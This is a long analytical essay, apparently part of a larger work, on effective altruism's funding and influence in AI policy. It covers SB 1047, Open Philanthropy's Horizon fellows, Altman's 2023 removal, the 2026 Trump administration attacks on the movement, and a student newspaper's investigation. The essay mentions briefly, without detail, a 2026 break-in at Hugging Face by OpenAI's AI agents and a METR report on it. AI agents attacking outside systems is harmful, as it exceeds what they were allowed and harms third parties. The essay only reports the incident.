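Others on Andreessen's side of the debate soon made the connection explicit. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to guard against catastrophes. In the Reason magazine article *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*, Brian Chau named the AI safety movement's rich backers as Bankman-Fried, Moskovitz and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Chau ran Alliance for the Future, a group that opposed the bill. After the governor vetoed it, Chau's newsletter, From the New World, called the same three men "Effective Altruism donors" and linked them to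 the Center for AI Safety, which had co-sponsored the bill. Fortune (2024) reported that Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, responded "EA just doing EA things" to a list of the bill's supporters with ties to the movement.

All three men gave money to AI safety, but the list is misleading. Bankman-Fried was in prison by 2024 and could not have been paying for a campaign in California. Naming him first links his fraud to two donors who had no part in it.

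Open Philanthropy's money had real influence here, but that influence was not very well hidden. According to an article quoted in From the New World, the Center for AI Safety had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy by the time it worked on the bill. The same article says legislators had turned to groups like this after ChatGPT came out partly because nobody else had shown up to advise them. The centre sponsored the bill under its own name, and while the legislature was still considering it, Fortune reported who funded the centre.

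The Nation (2024) found in August that none of the major AI companies supported SB 1047, and that Google and Meta had taken unusually strong positions against it. If the leading companies wanted regulation to shut out smaller rivals, as the bootlegger theory holds, they might have been expected to welcome the bill. Anthropic asked for changes that put it at odds with AI safety groups. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, accused the company of "lobbying to gut" the bill, according to Semafor's *The brewing storm over California's AI bill*. The two organisations disagreed even though Tallinn had helped found the institute and was among Anthropic's first funders.

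This one bill doesn't refute the theory, because a company can oppose one rule and want another. Altman had urged Congress to license companies that develop advanced AI, a rule that might have suited OpenAI better. Chau complained that the bill's supporters were presenting it as "an Anthropic-supported bill about bioterrorism", so the companies may not all have opposed it to the end. Andreessen's firm invests in AI and opposed SB 1047, so his claims need checking too.

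### The Horizon fellows in Washington

Andreessen wrote about donors in general terms, but four months later Politico published names and sums. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. These fellows work in an office for a limited time while an outside organisation pays them. A 1970 law allows non-profits to fund such fellows in Congress and the federal government.

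The non-profit was the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy "effectively created in 2022", according to Politico. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first group of Horizon fellows. Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, relied on three senators for AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow went straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for AI companies. Others worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

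Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said it had taken no active part in screening, training or placing fellows, even while Horizon's founders were still running the fellowship as Open Philanthropy's consultants. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the programme did not pursue particular policies or select people for their belief in long-term AI risks, and that Horizon did not direct fellows to particular congressional offices. Presumably the fellows and the offices chose each other.

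An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 makes this last answer less convincing. Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks and the long-term effects of technology, but also that it valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect any particular worldview. So the programme probably did not require particular beliefs, but its founders seem to have hoped for applicants with concerns like their own. Horizon's page about the fellowship no longer had this language when Politico looked.

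Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that congressional fellows should not work on subjects where their funder wants particular policies, or draft laws from which their backers might profit. He suggested that Horizon's fellows might have the second kind of conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Politico listed many such ties, and the people involved responded to some of the claims.

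| Tie that Politico reported | Reply |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 | Levine said the grant paid for safety work and bought no shares |
| Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021 | Moskovitz promised to put any returns back into philanthropy |
| Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants, sat on Anthropic's board | Levine said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company |
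| Karnofsky, formerly Open Philanthropy's chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president | Anthropic declined to comment on the record |
| Jason Matheny, head of the think tank RAND, became a trustee of Anthropic while RAND had Open Philanthropy grants | RAND said it had checked for conflicts and that Matheny had no financial stake |

These replies address personal profit better than influence, and a foundation can have a conflict of interest without seeking profit. Moskovitz may not have wanted to make more money from Anthropic, but he still had strong views on what the government should do about AI, and Stretton's first rule applies to those views whatever his financial position.

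People also disagreed about whether licensing would have benefited the AI companies. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought that only a few companies could cope with a licensing system, so it would entrench them. Levine replied that the proposed rules would especially burden the richest companies and leave smaller developers of less dangerous systems alone. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had publicly opposed licensing in June because it "looks like picking winners". His opposition is evidence against the claim that Open Philanthropy was seeking licensing for Anthropic's benefit.

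The concealment charge has better support, although many of the facts were already public. Politico took much of its material from the websites of Horizon and Open Philanthropy, including the fellows' biographies. But Levine and Zwetsloot, who both defended the arrangement, did not provide funding details that its critics wanted. Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on Horizon fellows after the first grant, explaining that the figure was still changing. Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

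The most secretive example Politico reported came from RAND. In April 2023, the month RAND received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy to study AI risks, RAND researcher Jeff Alstott emailed a licensing proposal to members of another philanthropic network. He asked them to keep the document and his name off the public internet. Drafts are often confidential, but Alstott said about 40 congressional staff from both parties had already seen this one. RAND said the proposal was not final and that funders had no influence over its conclusions.

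Other journalists simplified the allegation. Lazzaro (2023), writing in Fortune's AI newsletter, said that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". "Covertly" seems too strong, because the programme listed its fellows online. Politico found that the fellows attended meetings, and Open Philanthropy said on its website that they would help to draft bills. The senators' offices replied that the senators made the decisions and that senior staff supervised the fellows. Politico did not show that the fellows changed any law, and it gave no example of a fellow changing a bill to suit a donor. Such examples would be hard to find, because staff work is mostly private and a fellow who shares a donor's views needs no instructions.

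### Altman's removal from OpenAI

A month after Politico's report, critics turned from the donors' influence over Congress to their influence over a company, OpenAI. On 17 November 2023 its board removed Sam Altman as chief executive. A non-profit controlled OpenAI's commercial business, and the non-profit's directors were supposed to put the mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity ahead of investors' profits. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave unless the directors resigned, and Altman returned as chief executive within days.

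The board had six members before the firing. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, were on one side. On the other were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and the independent directors Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. According to Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023), all three independent directors had deep ties to effective altruism, but the evidence for those ties varies from one director to another.

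Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and was a director of strategy at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely. McCauley sat on the board of Effective Ventures, the parent charity of CEA, and MacAskill had named her among the movement's senior figures. Semafor linked D'Angelo to effective altruism on the grounds that he had worked with Moskovitz at Facebook, sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company and had similar worries about AI. This ties him to a donor more than to the movement. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* named only Toner and McCauley as having worked in effective altruism. Those two could not have removed Altman without Sutskever and D'Angelo, and D'Angelo stayed on the board after Altman came back.

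Investors and journalists blamed the movement within days. Vinod Khosla, who called himself OpenAI's first venture investor, wrote in The Information that the directors' "religion" of effective altruism could have delayed free doctors and near-free tutors for everyone. Fortune (2023) compared Altman with Bankman-Fried, two very different men whose companies both had links to the movement, but acknowledged that the situation at OpenAI was more complicated. The Wall Street Journal covered the firing in *How Effective Altruism Split Silicon Valley* (McMillan and Seetharaman, 2023). Semafor called the episode the movement's second major crisis in a year. It compared the directors, who apparently failed to consult lawyers or communications staff, with Bankman-Fried, who surrounded himself with fellow believers.

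This suspicion predated the firing. At a private dinner shortly beforehand, Peter Thiel had warned Altman about the movement's influence at OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Peter Thiel reportedly warned Sam Altman about AI safety conflicts*. So people close to the company already had an explanation when the board acted.

The board gave a different explanation. OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work. The announcement did not mention danger from any product. The directors offered almost no detail, which made it easier for others to attribute a motive to them.

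Toner gave examples in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said the board had learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had repeatedly misinformed them about the company's few formal safety procedures. A paper she co-published in October 2023 had compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. Toner said Altman then lied to other directors to try to get her off the board, when they were already seriously discussing whether to fire him (Fortune, 2024).

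By then the law firm WilmerHale had finished an investigation for a committee of OpenAI's new board. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's summary, published in March 2024, they found that the decision to remove Altman came from a loss of trust and "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development. They also found that the directors had acted within their authority, but too quickly and without hearing Altman's side, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

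This finding undermines the story that effective altruists fired Altman to stop a dangerous technology, but it deserves some caution because OpenAI had an interest in telling customers that nobody had found its products unsafe. The committee that hired the lawyers also used their findings to endorse Altman. OpenAI did not publish the full report, as OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted, so outsiders can't check how the lawyers separated concerns about safety from concerns about honesty.

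That separation is difficult because the directors depended on Altman to tell them whether OpenAI was being careful, as sworn testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI showed in 2026. McCauley said the board had "buckets of concerns", which The Mendocino Voice (2026) listed as resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from OpenAI's senior leaders. She worried about whether the board could oversee the business at all when the stakes for safety were about to rise. OpenAI's use of GPT-4 in India was one of the directors' warning signs, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. Altman's honesty mattered so much to the board partly because of safety, even if no director thought a particular product was about to cause a disaster.

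Like Toner and McCauley, Sutskever and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, accused Altman of dishonesty. Both testified that he had lied to or misled them, according to Musk's lawyer in a later report by The Mendocino Voice. Altman told the court he disagreed. Neither of them had Toner's or McCauley's history in effective altruism, which makes it less likely that effective altruists invented the complaint.

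The evidence most awkward for the movement is Sutskever's testimony that OpenAI's board discussed a merger with Anthropic after the firing. He gave it in a deposition two years later (Drew, *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*). The merger would probably have put Dario Amodei in charge of both companies. According to Marketing AI Institute, Sutskever said that Toner had suggested the merger, and Toner publicly disputed this. The talks soon failed because of practical obstacles. Handing OpenAI to a rival whose founders had their own links to effective altruism would naturally look like a takeover by the movement, though a board that had just lost its chief executive and expected to lose its staff also had ordinary reasons to want another company to take over OpenAI.

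There was also some concealment, though by the company. In September 2023 OpenAI told a journalist that "none of our board members are effective altruists", Semafor reported. OpenAI could defend the statement because the movement has no membership list, but it gave a false impression of a board that included McCauley. Reardon later warned about this kind of evasion. The denial made the directors' history look more sinister when reporters described it in November.

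The directors held their seats openly and used a power that OpenAI's own rules gave them, and none of this evidence shows that Moskovitz or another donor told them what to do. The episode does show that people from one small network had reached positions where they could help remove the head of a leading AI company, although they could not make the decision last once employees and investors opposed it. Tallinn, who had put millions into the movement's non-profits and AI start-ups, told Semafor that the crisis showed "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes", and he thought the world should not rely on them.

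### How others pay for influence, and what disclosure could fix

Other groups paid for people in government before Open Philanthropy did. Levine and Zwetsloot pointed out that TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science also fund congressional fellows. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had co-written a White House document on AI rights, compared the network to one built by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. "It's the same playbook", he told Politico. He was criticizing both, but his comparison also means the movement was using a method Washington already tolerated.

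Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes AI regulation, has since raised $140 million for the 2026 elections, according to Common Dreams, with backing from executives at OpenAI, Palantir and Andreessen Horowitz. That is more than 45 times what Open Philanthropy first set aside for the Horizon fellows, though the comparison is imperfect because the two sums buy different things. Voters can see a political advertisement and look up who paid for it. A fellow works inside a senator's office, and people who receive the fellow's emails may assume they come from an ordinary employee. Funding staff may therefore call for more disclosure than funding advertisements, even when the sums are much smaller.

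Open Philanthropy was also an unusually large funder in a small field. It gave Georgetown's technology centre $55 million before the centre launched in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. It supported RAND and the Center for a New American Security too. A senator could hear about AI from a fellow, a witness at a hearing and a think tank without realising that the same donor had helped to fund all three. The think tanks insist that they reach their own conclusions.

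David Skaggs, who had chaired the board of the office that investigates ethics complaints in the House of Representatives, told Politico that there should be "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". He imagined the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC paying for foreign policy experts in Congress through a foundation that only appeared to be independent. Most people would want to know about such an arrangement even if they supported Israel and thought the experts were good at their jobs.

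An adequate disclosure for a fellow would name the original donor as well as the non-profit that pays the salary. It would also state the amount, the fellow's previous employer, how the programme chose its fellows and who arranged the placement. The donor would list any investments in AI companies and any staff or close relatives who help to run them. Think tank witnesses would name their main funders when they testify. The same rules would have to apply to fellows whose money comes from AI companies, or from people such as Schmidt. Because disclosing a conflict doesn't remove it, a fellow could also avoid working on bills that affect a company in which the donor has a stake, as Stretton proposed.

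Such records would need to show what the money was for. In 2026 the Bull Moose Project, a political group, claimed that donors around Coefficient Giving had given more than $611 million to candidates, "dark money" groups and AI safety organisations. The Pixel Envy blog post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called the New York Post's account of the group's report deceptive. Even a correct total is not very useful if it combines donations to politicians with research grants. By then David Sacks, an investor who became President Trump's adviser on AI, was one of many people attacking the movement's influence, so clear records would have helped its defenders as well as its critics.

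For OpenAI, the equivalent would have been a plain description of each director's past and present connections, followed by the full WilmerHale report with confidential details removed. Readers could then have judged how much the directors' backgrounds explained their actions.

Disclosure would answer the charge that donors hid their influence, but some critics object to the influence itself. Raji told Politico that the groups concerned with present harms were too poorly funded and loosely organised to compete with Open Philanthropy's network, and publishing the network's accounts would not change that. It would help to have more donors with different views, and if Congress hired its own experts. Zwetsloot likewise said he hoped government offices would one day have enough permanent technical staff to make fellowships like Horizon's unnecessary.

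## The Trump administration's case against effective altruism

In September 2026 the US government began attacking effective altruism by name. Officials blamed the movement for warnings about AI, and argued that slowing down in response would let China overtake the United States. They repeated earlier critics' complaints about ideology and donors, and added that the movement's values were un-American.

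### How the movement became a target

Critics on the right had been objecting to effective altruists in government for at least a year. In September 2025 Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* quoted an unnamed former Defense Department official who accused Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, of placing people with an "AI-doomerism worldview" in government and contractor jobs. The article cited a 2017 talk in which Matheny told effective altruists there was "a lot of low-hanging fruit" for them in government and even fairly junior staff could have great influence. RAND replied that Matheny values a wide range of views and wants to encourage talented young people to enter public service.

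In February 2026 Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on using Claude, its AI model, for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that work without human intervention, according to Singer's newspaper column *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*. This refusal may explain why Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained that effective altruism's "sanctimonious rhetoric" served to "strong arm the United States military into submission". *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the complaint without a date.

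The events that led directly to the September attacks began with a break-in by OpenAI's agents, which Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, cited the incident when he introduced an AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, according to Duncan's *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026), though Singer's account implies the 9th. Coxon wrote that AI's own developers sincerely thought it might kill everyone by the end of the decade. On 12 September Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling for slower development. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, broadly agreed with him.

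Trump answered on Monday 14 September, writing that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Hours later he phoned in to a live event for a podcast that David Sacks co-hosts, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. "The whole thing is a hoax," he told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia.

By the next day, the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). The words appeared over a picture of Trump saluting. On 15 September, Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety "comes from a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Singer believes Michael was the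 first to say publicly that effective altruism was behind Amodei's appeal. Two days later, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described an organised effort to portray effective altruists as the enemy.

A memo about effective altruism began circulating in the White House in the week of 21 September. Curi and Caputo (2026), who obtained a copy for Axios, report in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that a Trump political adviser who doesn't work at the White House wrote it. The adviser claimed that the movement "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the builders of its network. Under the label "The Anthropic knot", the adviser described their personal ties to the movement, including Daniela's marriage to Karnofsky. Anthropic's leaders deny belonging to the movement. Singer, who also quotes the memo, says its title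 presents it as opposition research, the material that campaigns collect to damage an opponent.

Effective altruists were a convenient target. In a 2024 survey that Forlini cites, 70% of them leaned left and their average age was about 32. Sources told Curi and Caputo that, with congressional elections approaching, Trump's allies saw Amodei as an easy opponent because of his politics and his focus on safety. Forlini describes the attacks as an attempt to discredit public worry about AI before it could lead to legislation.

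The administration was less united in private. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent often wanted more government scrutiny of AI and were meeting other officials almost daily to discuss possible safeguards, according to the Hindustan Times article. Bessent feared that AI-led cyberattacks could severely disrupt the banking system. Senior members of Trump's own government had therefore come to share part of the alarm, which counts against the claim that effective altruists manufactured it.

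### Exaggerated warnings and the race with China

Trump's case starts with the claim that AI will not do what its critics fear. In a post quoted in Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026), he wrote that the people predicting destruction by AI had recently predicted destruction by climate change, and had moved on to a new hoax when that one failed. He added that they worked for others who did not have America's interests at heart.

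Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, made a fuller argument on Fox News on 16 September. He called effective altruism the dominant culture of Silicon Valley's AI labs and "a doomsday cult", according to Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026). He said its members had predicted the end of humanity since the early 2000s, before AI "was a thing", so their fears could not have come from studying real systems. He thought they were obsessed with creating a "machine god", and that the practical alternative was to use AI to create jobs and make Americans richer. Townhall's commentator accepted that fraud, deepfakes and cyberattacks are real dangers, but thought existing laws and targeted safeguards could deal with many of them.

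Sankar is right that the fear came before the technology. Yudkowsky gave his warnings long before anyone had built a useful language model, and Singer traces the idea to the computing pioneer Alan Turing in the 1950s. People who formed a view that early deserve some suspicion, because they may fit later events to it. But an early prediction can still be right, and there are now systems to test it on. The attack on Hugging Face is hard to reconcile with Sankar's claim that the fears have no basis in technical reality, though it does not show that AI could kill everyone.

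The administration's second argument, as Scribner describes it, is that the AI safety worldview would put the United States at risk of falling behind China. If American companies slow down while Chinese ones continue, China could get the economic and military advantages of advanced AI first. According to Forlini, officials also worry that a slowdown could bring down a stock market that AI companies have pushed up.

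The China argument is stronger than the hoax argument because it would hold even if every warning were accurate. A pause by American companies alone might only change who builds the dangerous system. Singer admits that no company or country wants to be left behind, and that nobody has worked out how to slow development worldwide. But this is a reason to seek an international agreement, and Amodei and Altman told the UN Security Council later that month that no state or company could manage the risks alone. The China argument also has nothing to do with effective altruism, since a general who had never heard of the movement could raise an equally good objection to a pause.

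### The movement as a cult or a vanguard

A source close to the administration told Curi and Caputo that Amodei embodied a "globalist approach to innovation" that conflicted with Trump's America First agenda. "Globalist" is a pejorative term for people accused of putting international interests before their own country's. Yáñez-Richards (2026), in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*, a report for the Spanish news agency EFE, attributes the word to the memo. Curi and Caputo attribute it only to their source, though they describe the memo as an attempt to portray effective altruism as a fringe, cultish group.

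The cult accusation fits the close-knit social life of AI safety researchers better than it fits the way effective altruism is organised. The movement has no leader who can give orders and no membership to revoke, and many people on its forum attack its most prominent figures.

Sankar made a version of this complaint in a post on X, which ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026) quotes in Spanish. He compared the obsession with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism, in which a small revolutionary party, the vanguard, leads the workers. He wrote that the old vanguard justified its leadership by claiming special knowledge of history's inevitable course, while the new one claims special knowledge of humanity's probable course. He argued that both use an elaborate theory to conclude that a few enlightened people must restrain everyone else for their own good.

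The comparison to Lenin's party has some merit, since most voters can't check a forecast of extinction, and Rao had already criticized effective altruists for acting on models they rarely question. But Lenin's party seized power, while Amodei published an essay asking for coordination. He also wasn't clearly opposing the public's wishes, since 66% of American adults agreed in an Ipsos poll that AI development needed to slow down, according to Singer. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, a blog post by thezvi, who takes AI risk seriously, quotes the researcher David Shor's finding that large majorities in both parties supported immediate government action even after being reminded about China. However, Shor also ranked AI only 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters, so this support may not be strong.

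Sankar's objection applies to AI companies too. When a handful of executives decide to build a possibly dangerous system as fast as they can, they are also choosing for everyone else. Trump's answer is that a strong and smart president is the only guardrail AI needs, but that depends on one person's judgement.

### "Shrimp over families"

The adviser's memo accused effective altruists of preferring "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families", people who don't exist yet over people alive today, and possible machine minds over Americans. It also brought up abortion and veganism, but didn't tie any of this directly to Amodei.

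These accusations exaggerate a real feature of the movement's ethics. Effective altruists try to count equal benefits equally, wherever people live, and money usually goes further in poor countries. A later essay in The New Republic gives the example of an American programme that spends $10,000 a week helping former prisoners find work. A bed net costs between $2 and $5, and the essay assumes that 600 nets save one child's life, so the same $10,000 would save between three and eight children. That estimate may be too optimistic, because the GiveWell totals in Singer's column ($2.6 billion in donations and 340,000 lives) imply a cost of about $7,600 per life. Even at that price, $10,000 would save at least one life, and many effective altruists would choose the nets.

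The same reasoning leads some effective altruists to care about shrimp. Farms raise so many that a donor who thinks one shrimp matters very little can still conclude that improving the lives of millions matters a lot. In 2025, MacAskill also put the welfare and rights of AI systems on his list of neglected problems.

The memo's slogans reflect a serious moral disagreement. Compact's *misanthropic altruism*, an essay that Pirate Wires reprinted in July 2026, argues that people's duties and affections grow out of particular relationships. On this view, parents are not wrong to love their own daughter more than a stranger on another continent, and philosophy should not try to correct them. The essay says that after the Second World War intellectuals came to treat loyalty to family, nation and religion as a source of fascism, and that this made people more receptive to Singer's impartial ethics.

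Effective altruists can reply that someone who gives away 10% of their income still has 90% for their family and neighbours. This answers the objection about private life better than the one about government, because citizens can reasonably expect their government to put them first. But even someone who rejects impartial ethics has reason to care about AI risk, because a person who cared only about American families would still want to know whether AI might kill them.

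The memo is also misleading about the movement's priorities. Singer cites a 2024 survey of about 1,850 effective altruists in which 61% of respondents would have devoted the movement's resources to relieving the present suffering of people and animals. Only 35% leaned towards long-term causes, which then included AI safety. Singer concedes that concern about AI has since grown a great deal.

### Sacks's "Doomer Industrial Complex"

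Sacks, the Trump adviser and investor, argues that organisations linked to effective altruism belong to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" pushing for AI regulation that could make the United States less competitive. The phrase plays on President Eisenhower's warning about a "military-industrial complex" of generals and arms manufacturers who benefited from high military spending.

Sacks has a better factual basis for this than Trump has for calling the risk a hoax. Open Philanthropy paid for researchers, campaigners and congressional fellows who worked on that risk, and in his 2017 talk Matheny openly encouraged effective altruists to seek influence in government. So there was a deliberate effort to bring people worried about AI into policymaking. But most of these groups differ from an industry lobby, which would profit from the rules it wants, because they have little to sell, though their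 staff do benefit from continued funding.

Sacks has financial interests of his own. Government ethics officials required his investment firm to sell some of its AI holdings, but it kept others and owns stakes in many AI start-ups. According to the Hindustan Times article, he persuaded Trump in a last-minute call in May to scrap an executive order that would have subjected AI models to an extended government review, and Trump later signed a weaker version. Some administration officials privately looked into whether Sacks could profit from blocking regulation. Financial ties don't show that an argument is wrong, whether they are Sacks's investments or a safety researcher's grant from Coefficient Giving.

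### What the mention of FTX adds

Bankman-Fried appears in the memo, but Curi and Caputo point out that the adviser does not connect him with any of the moral views the memo attacks. Scribner mentions him only to explain how the movement lost its good reputation. The essay in Compact says his downfall led many effective altruists to give up the label, which makes them sound as if they have something to hide.

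The scandal gives readers who know nothing about AI policy a convicted criminal to associate with the movement. It is also fair evidence that some of the movement's leaders misjudged a donor. It is not evidence about whether AI agents are dangerous or whether a slowdown would help China, and Bankman-Fried's fund had been closed for almost four years when Amodei called for a slowdown. The most relevant lesson from FTX would be that people who think the stakes are enormous may deceive others for the greater good. To apply it to the AI debate, critics would have to show that someone was being deceived in 2026. In October 2026 The Stanford Review, a student newspaper at Stanford University, tried to show something close to this.

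### The Stanford Review's investigation

The Review accused effective altruists of a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. It claimed they had exploited the attack on Hugging Face, a letter that AI company employees signed in July, and Coxon's resignation. It supported these claims mainly with chains of personal and financial ties. One chain links the employees' letter to FTX through Page Hedley, a leader of Guidelight AI Standards, a non-profit that helped with the letter.

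| Link, according to the Review | Kind of tie | What it proves if correct |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelight gave the letter organisational support | Direct involvement | Guidelight helped the people behind the letter |
| Hedley is one of Guidelight's leaders | Current job | Hedley may have influenced that help |
| Hedley has had an EA Forum account since 2015 and spoke at EA Global in 2016 | Personal interest | Hedley has known the movement for a decade |
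| Hedley was a director at Longview from 2024 to 2025 | Past employer | Hedley knew people who advise the movement's donors |
| The FTX Future Fund gave Longview $17.9 million | Grant to a past employer | Longview took Bankman-Fried's money before Hedley worked there |
| Hedley advises the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving | Grant to another organisation | Hedley has a current tie to a group that Coefficient Giving funds |

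Only the first link concerns the letter itself. The link to FTX is especially weak, because the Future Fund closed in November 2022 and Hedley did not join Longview until 2024. Together the links make it likely that Hedley shares some of the movement's concerns and knows some of its funders, but they do not show that Longview or Coefficient Giving asked for the letter, paid for it or knew about it beforehand. The Review produces no grant for the letter or messages planning it, either of which would show such involvement.

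A second chain connects METR's report on the Hugging Face attack with Amodei's essay. The Review begins with Beth Barnes, METR's founder, who has had an EA Forum account since 2014 and started an effective altruism society in Exeter in 2015. Founding a student society is much better evidence of commitment than having a forum account, which proves very little because people also join forums to argue with their members.

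The Review next points out that METR began inside the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded. This institutional tie is real, and CEA itself describes METR as a spinoff of the centre. The Review then says that Christiano lived and worked with Amodei in the 2010s, which shows that they knew each other well. Amodei's essay came out 17 days after METR's report. But the Review gives no evidence for the last step in its argument, that METR timed or wrote its report to help Amodei, or that Amodei knew what it would find. These ties are one more reason to check METR's findings against OpenAI's own report.

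Chains like these are easy to find in a small field, whether or not anyone is coordinating. If half of all people working on AI safety (an invented figure) had a forum account, a former employer or a grant that connected them with effective altruism, the chance that at least one of six chosen at random had such a tie would be 1 − (1/2)⁶, or about 98%. Finding a tie is therefore almost no evidence that the six were working together. An investigator could use the same method to implicate the Review. Peter Thiel co-founded both the newspaper and Palantir, where Sankar works, but he also spoke at an effective altruist conference and backed OpenAI. These ties don't show that Palantir ordered the investigation.

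The Review's best evidence of coordination is the timing. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted his resignation thread. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, but three accounts shared the thread within 15 minutes. One belonged to the general counsel of Encode AI, the other non-profit that had supported the employees' letter, and another to Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts about AI. If these times are right, Coxon arranged the interview beforehand, and some people in AI safety probably knew the thread was coming. Such coordinated publicity is common when someone resigns in protest, and it does not show that anyone planned the events of the previous two months.

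Some details in the investigation also conflict with other accounts. The Review says the Hugging Face attack was disclosed on 21 July, but Hugging Face had announced it five days earlier. It says Tallinn leads the Future of Life Institute, but Max Tegmark was the institute's president when it fought over California's AI bill. The Review concedes that the proposed slowdown could reduce the risk from AI, but it still questions the movement's "ultimate motives" without suggesting any.

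### Replies from Singer, The New Republic and CEA

Singer wrote that he at first thought the Defense Department's post was satire. He wondered how an administration that had created a Department of Government Efficiency could object to helping people effectively, and he pointed to the lives that GiveWell's donors have saved. He thought the memo overstated his importance by calling him a major intellectual forerunner of the movement. He also complained that it revived his most controversial ethical opinions without explaining them or showing that they had influenced effective altruism.

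His defence is most persuasive on AI, because he has often criticized effective altruists for paying too much attention to extinction. He says he has never been an AI doomer, but he thinks controlling AI is no longer a long-term question, since it could do terrible harm without killing everyone. He mainly fears that Trump will turn AI safety into a partisan issue, as he did with climate change, and make international cooperation impossible. Effective altruism's record of saving lives does less to answer the administration's case, because few of the administration's allies objected to bed nets.

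An essayist in The New Republic mocked the administration's "unceasing hostility to both effectiveness and altruism", but also argued that effective altruism gives very rich people a moral excuse for accumulating wealth and power. The essayist sees three dangerous tendencies in the movement: deference to a chosen elite, support for concentrating money and power, and disregard for people's wellbeing and agency. The example given is Bankman-Fried, who was apparently interested in buying the island nation of Nauru as a refuge from which effective altruists could repopulate the world. In *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, Futrelle (2026) likewise considers the movement's excesses far worse than the doomerism Trump complains about.

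Sankar and the New Republic essay both object to people who think they know best, but they draw opposite lessons. Sankar wants to stop effective altruists from restraining American technology companies, while the essay argues that the movement helped to excuse the wealth and power of those companies' owners. The essay also points out that the two camps overlap, since Thiel and Musk have both funded parts of the movement.

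Zachary Robinson, the head of CEA, decided to explain the movement more openly. He told Agence France-Presse that its ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes", according to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), published on 9 November. He saw an opportunity in the curiosity created by the White House's attention. He acknowledged that AI safety currently gets the most emphasis, but said it would be "false to say EA is AI safety", because global health still receives much more money. Sjir Hoeijmakers, the head of Giving What We Can, thought it was good that the movement has no leader or spokesperson, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

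Robinson's approach is close to what Reardon and MacAskill recommended in 2025. It could help with people who have only seen the phrase "shrimp over families" and would like to know what effective altruists do with their money. It is less likely to change the minds of readers who agree with the essay in Compact, because they understand that effective altruists value strangers as much as neighbours and object to that.

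## What the collapse cost AI risk groups in money, trust and public standing

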